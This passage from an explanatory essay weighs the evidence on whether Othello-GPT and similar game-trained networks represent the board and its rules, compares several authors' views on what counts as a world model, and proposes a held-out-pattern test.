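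The networks may also have been stronger than the paper's main text suggests. The main text gives top-1 legality as about 90%, but an appendix lists 99.2% to 99.9%. If the appendix is right, weak next-move prediction cannot explain the poor results on the random labels. Both results could be true of one network that represents the board in its middle layers and keeps mostly the legal moves at the end, where a newly trained output would normally read its activations. The edits described in the previous section suggest that Othello-GPT is organised this way, but nobody has shown the same for these networks.

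### Does a collection of local rules count as a world model?

The dispute is partly about what "world model" means. A world model represents both the state and how the state changes, and the evidence for the first is much better than for the second.

Beckmann and Queloz argue that Othello-GPT has a real model of the board. They answer a sceptic who compares the network with a climate simulation, in which an expert can find jet streams although no variable stands for one. They reply that a simple linear probe can read the board from the network, that editing this representation changes the network's moves, and that the probe's directions for neighbouring squares lie close together. They acknowledge that they did not test whether the network uses this closeness. Yuan and Søgaard also see the similar features of their seven models as evidence for a world model, though the networks could just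 as well share a similar collection of local rules.

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish keeping track of a changing situation from grasping a compact principle that unifies the facts, and they credit Othello-GPT with the first. On this view, a network that relies on many small, local rules can still track the board, just as a person can give correct change from memorised sums without knowing a general method of subtraction.

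Vafa and colleagues also require a network with a world model to draw on it when learning a new task from a few examples, as physicists apply Newton's laws to problems other than orbits. They conclude that the Othello networks rely on heuristics, and cite the 2024 post in support. Their requirement is reasonable for anyone who wants to use a model outside the task it trained on, but a network that represents the board can still fail it if further training doesn't make use of that representation.

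*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* takes a middle position, treating understanding as a matter of degree. Its test is whether a system's internal model predicts reliably and describes real regularities more briefly than a list of cases would. By that standard, 960 patterns do well, since they cover every position in a game that already has 3.8 billion possible boards after 13 moves, but they are still much longer than the one-sentence rule that generates them. The paper suggests that deep learning often produces this kind of "fractured" understanding, made of fragments that each work within their own range.

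The board edits are good evidence that Othello-GPT represents the board state and uses it. It is much less certain that the network also represents the rules in a general form, because the neurons that researchers have explained fit a long list of local rules at least as well as a general procedure. A direct test would be to remove from training every game in which one particular pattern makes a move legal, then see whether the network accepts that move when the pattern appears. A general rule would cover the missing pattern, but a collection of local rules would not. In Marosi and Antal's chess experiment, which came close to this test, practice with knight checks did not teach the network to block other checks.
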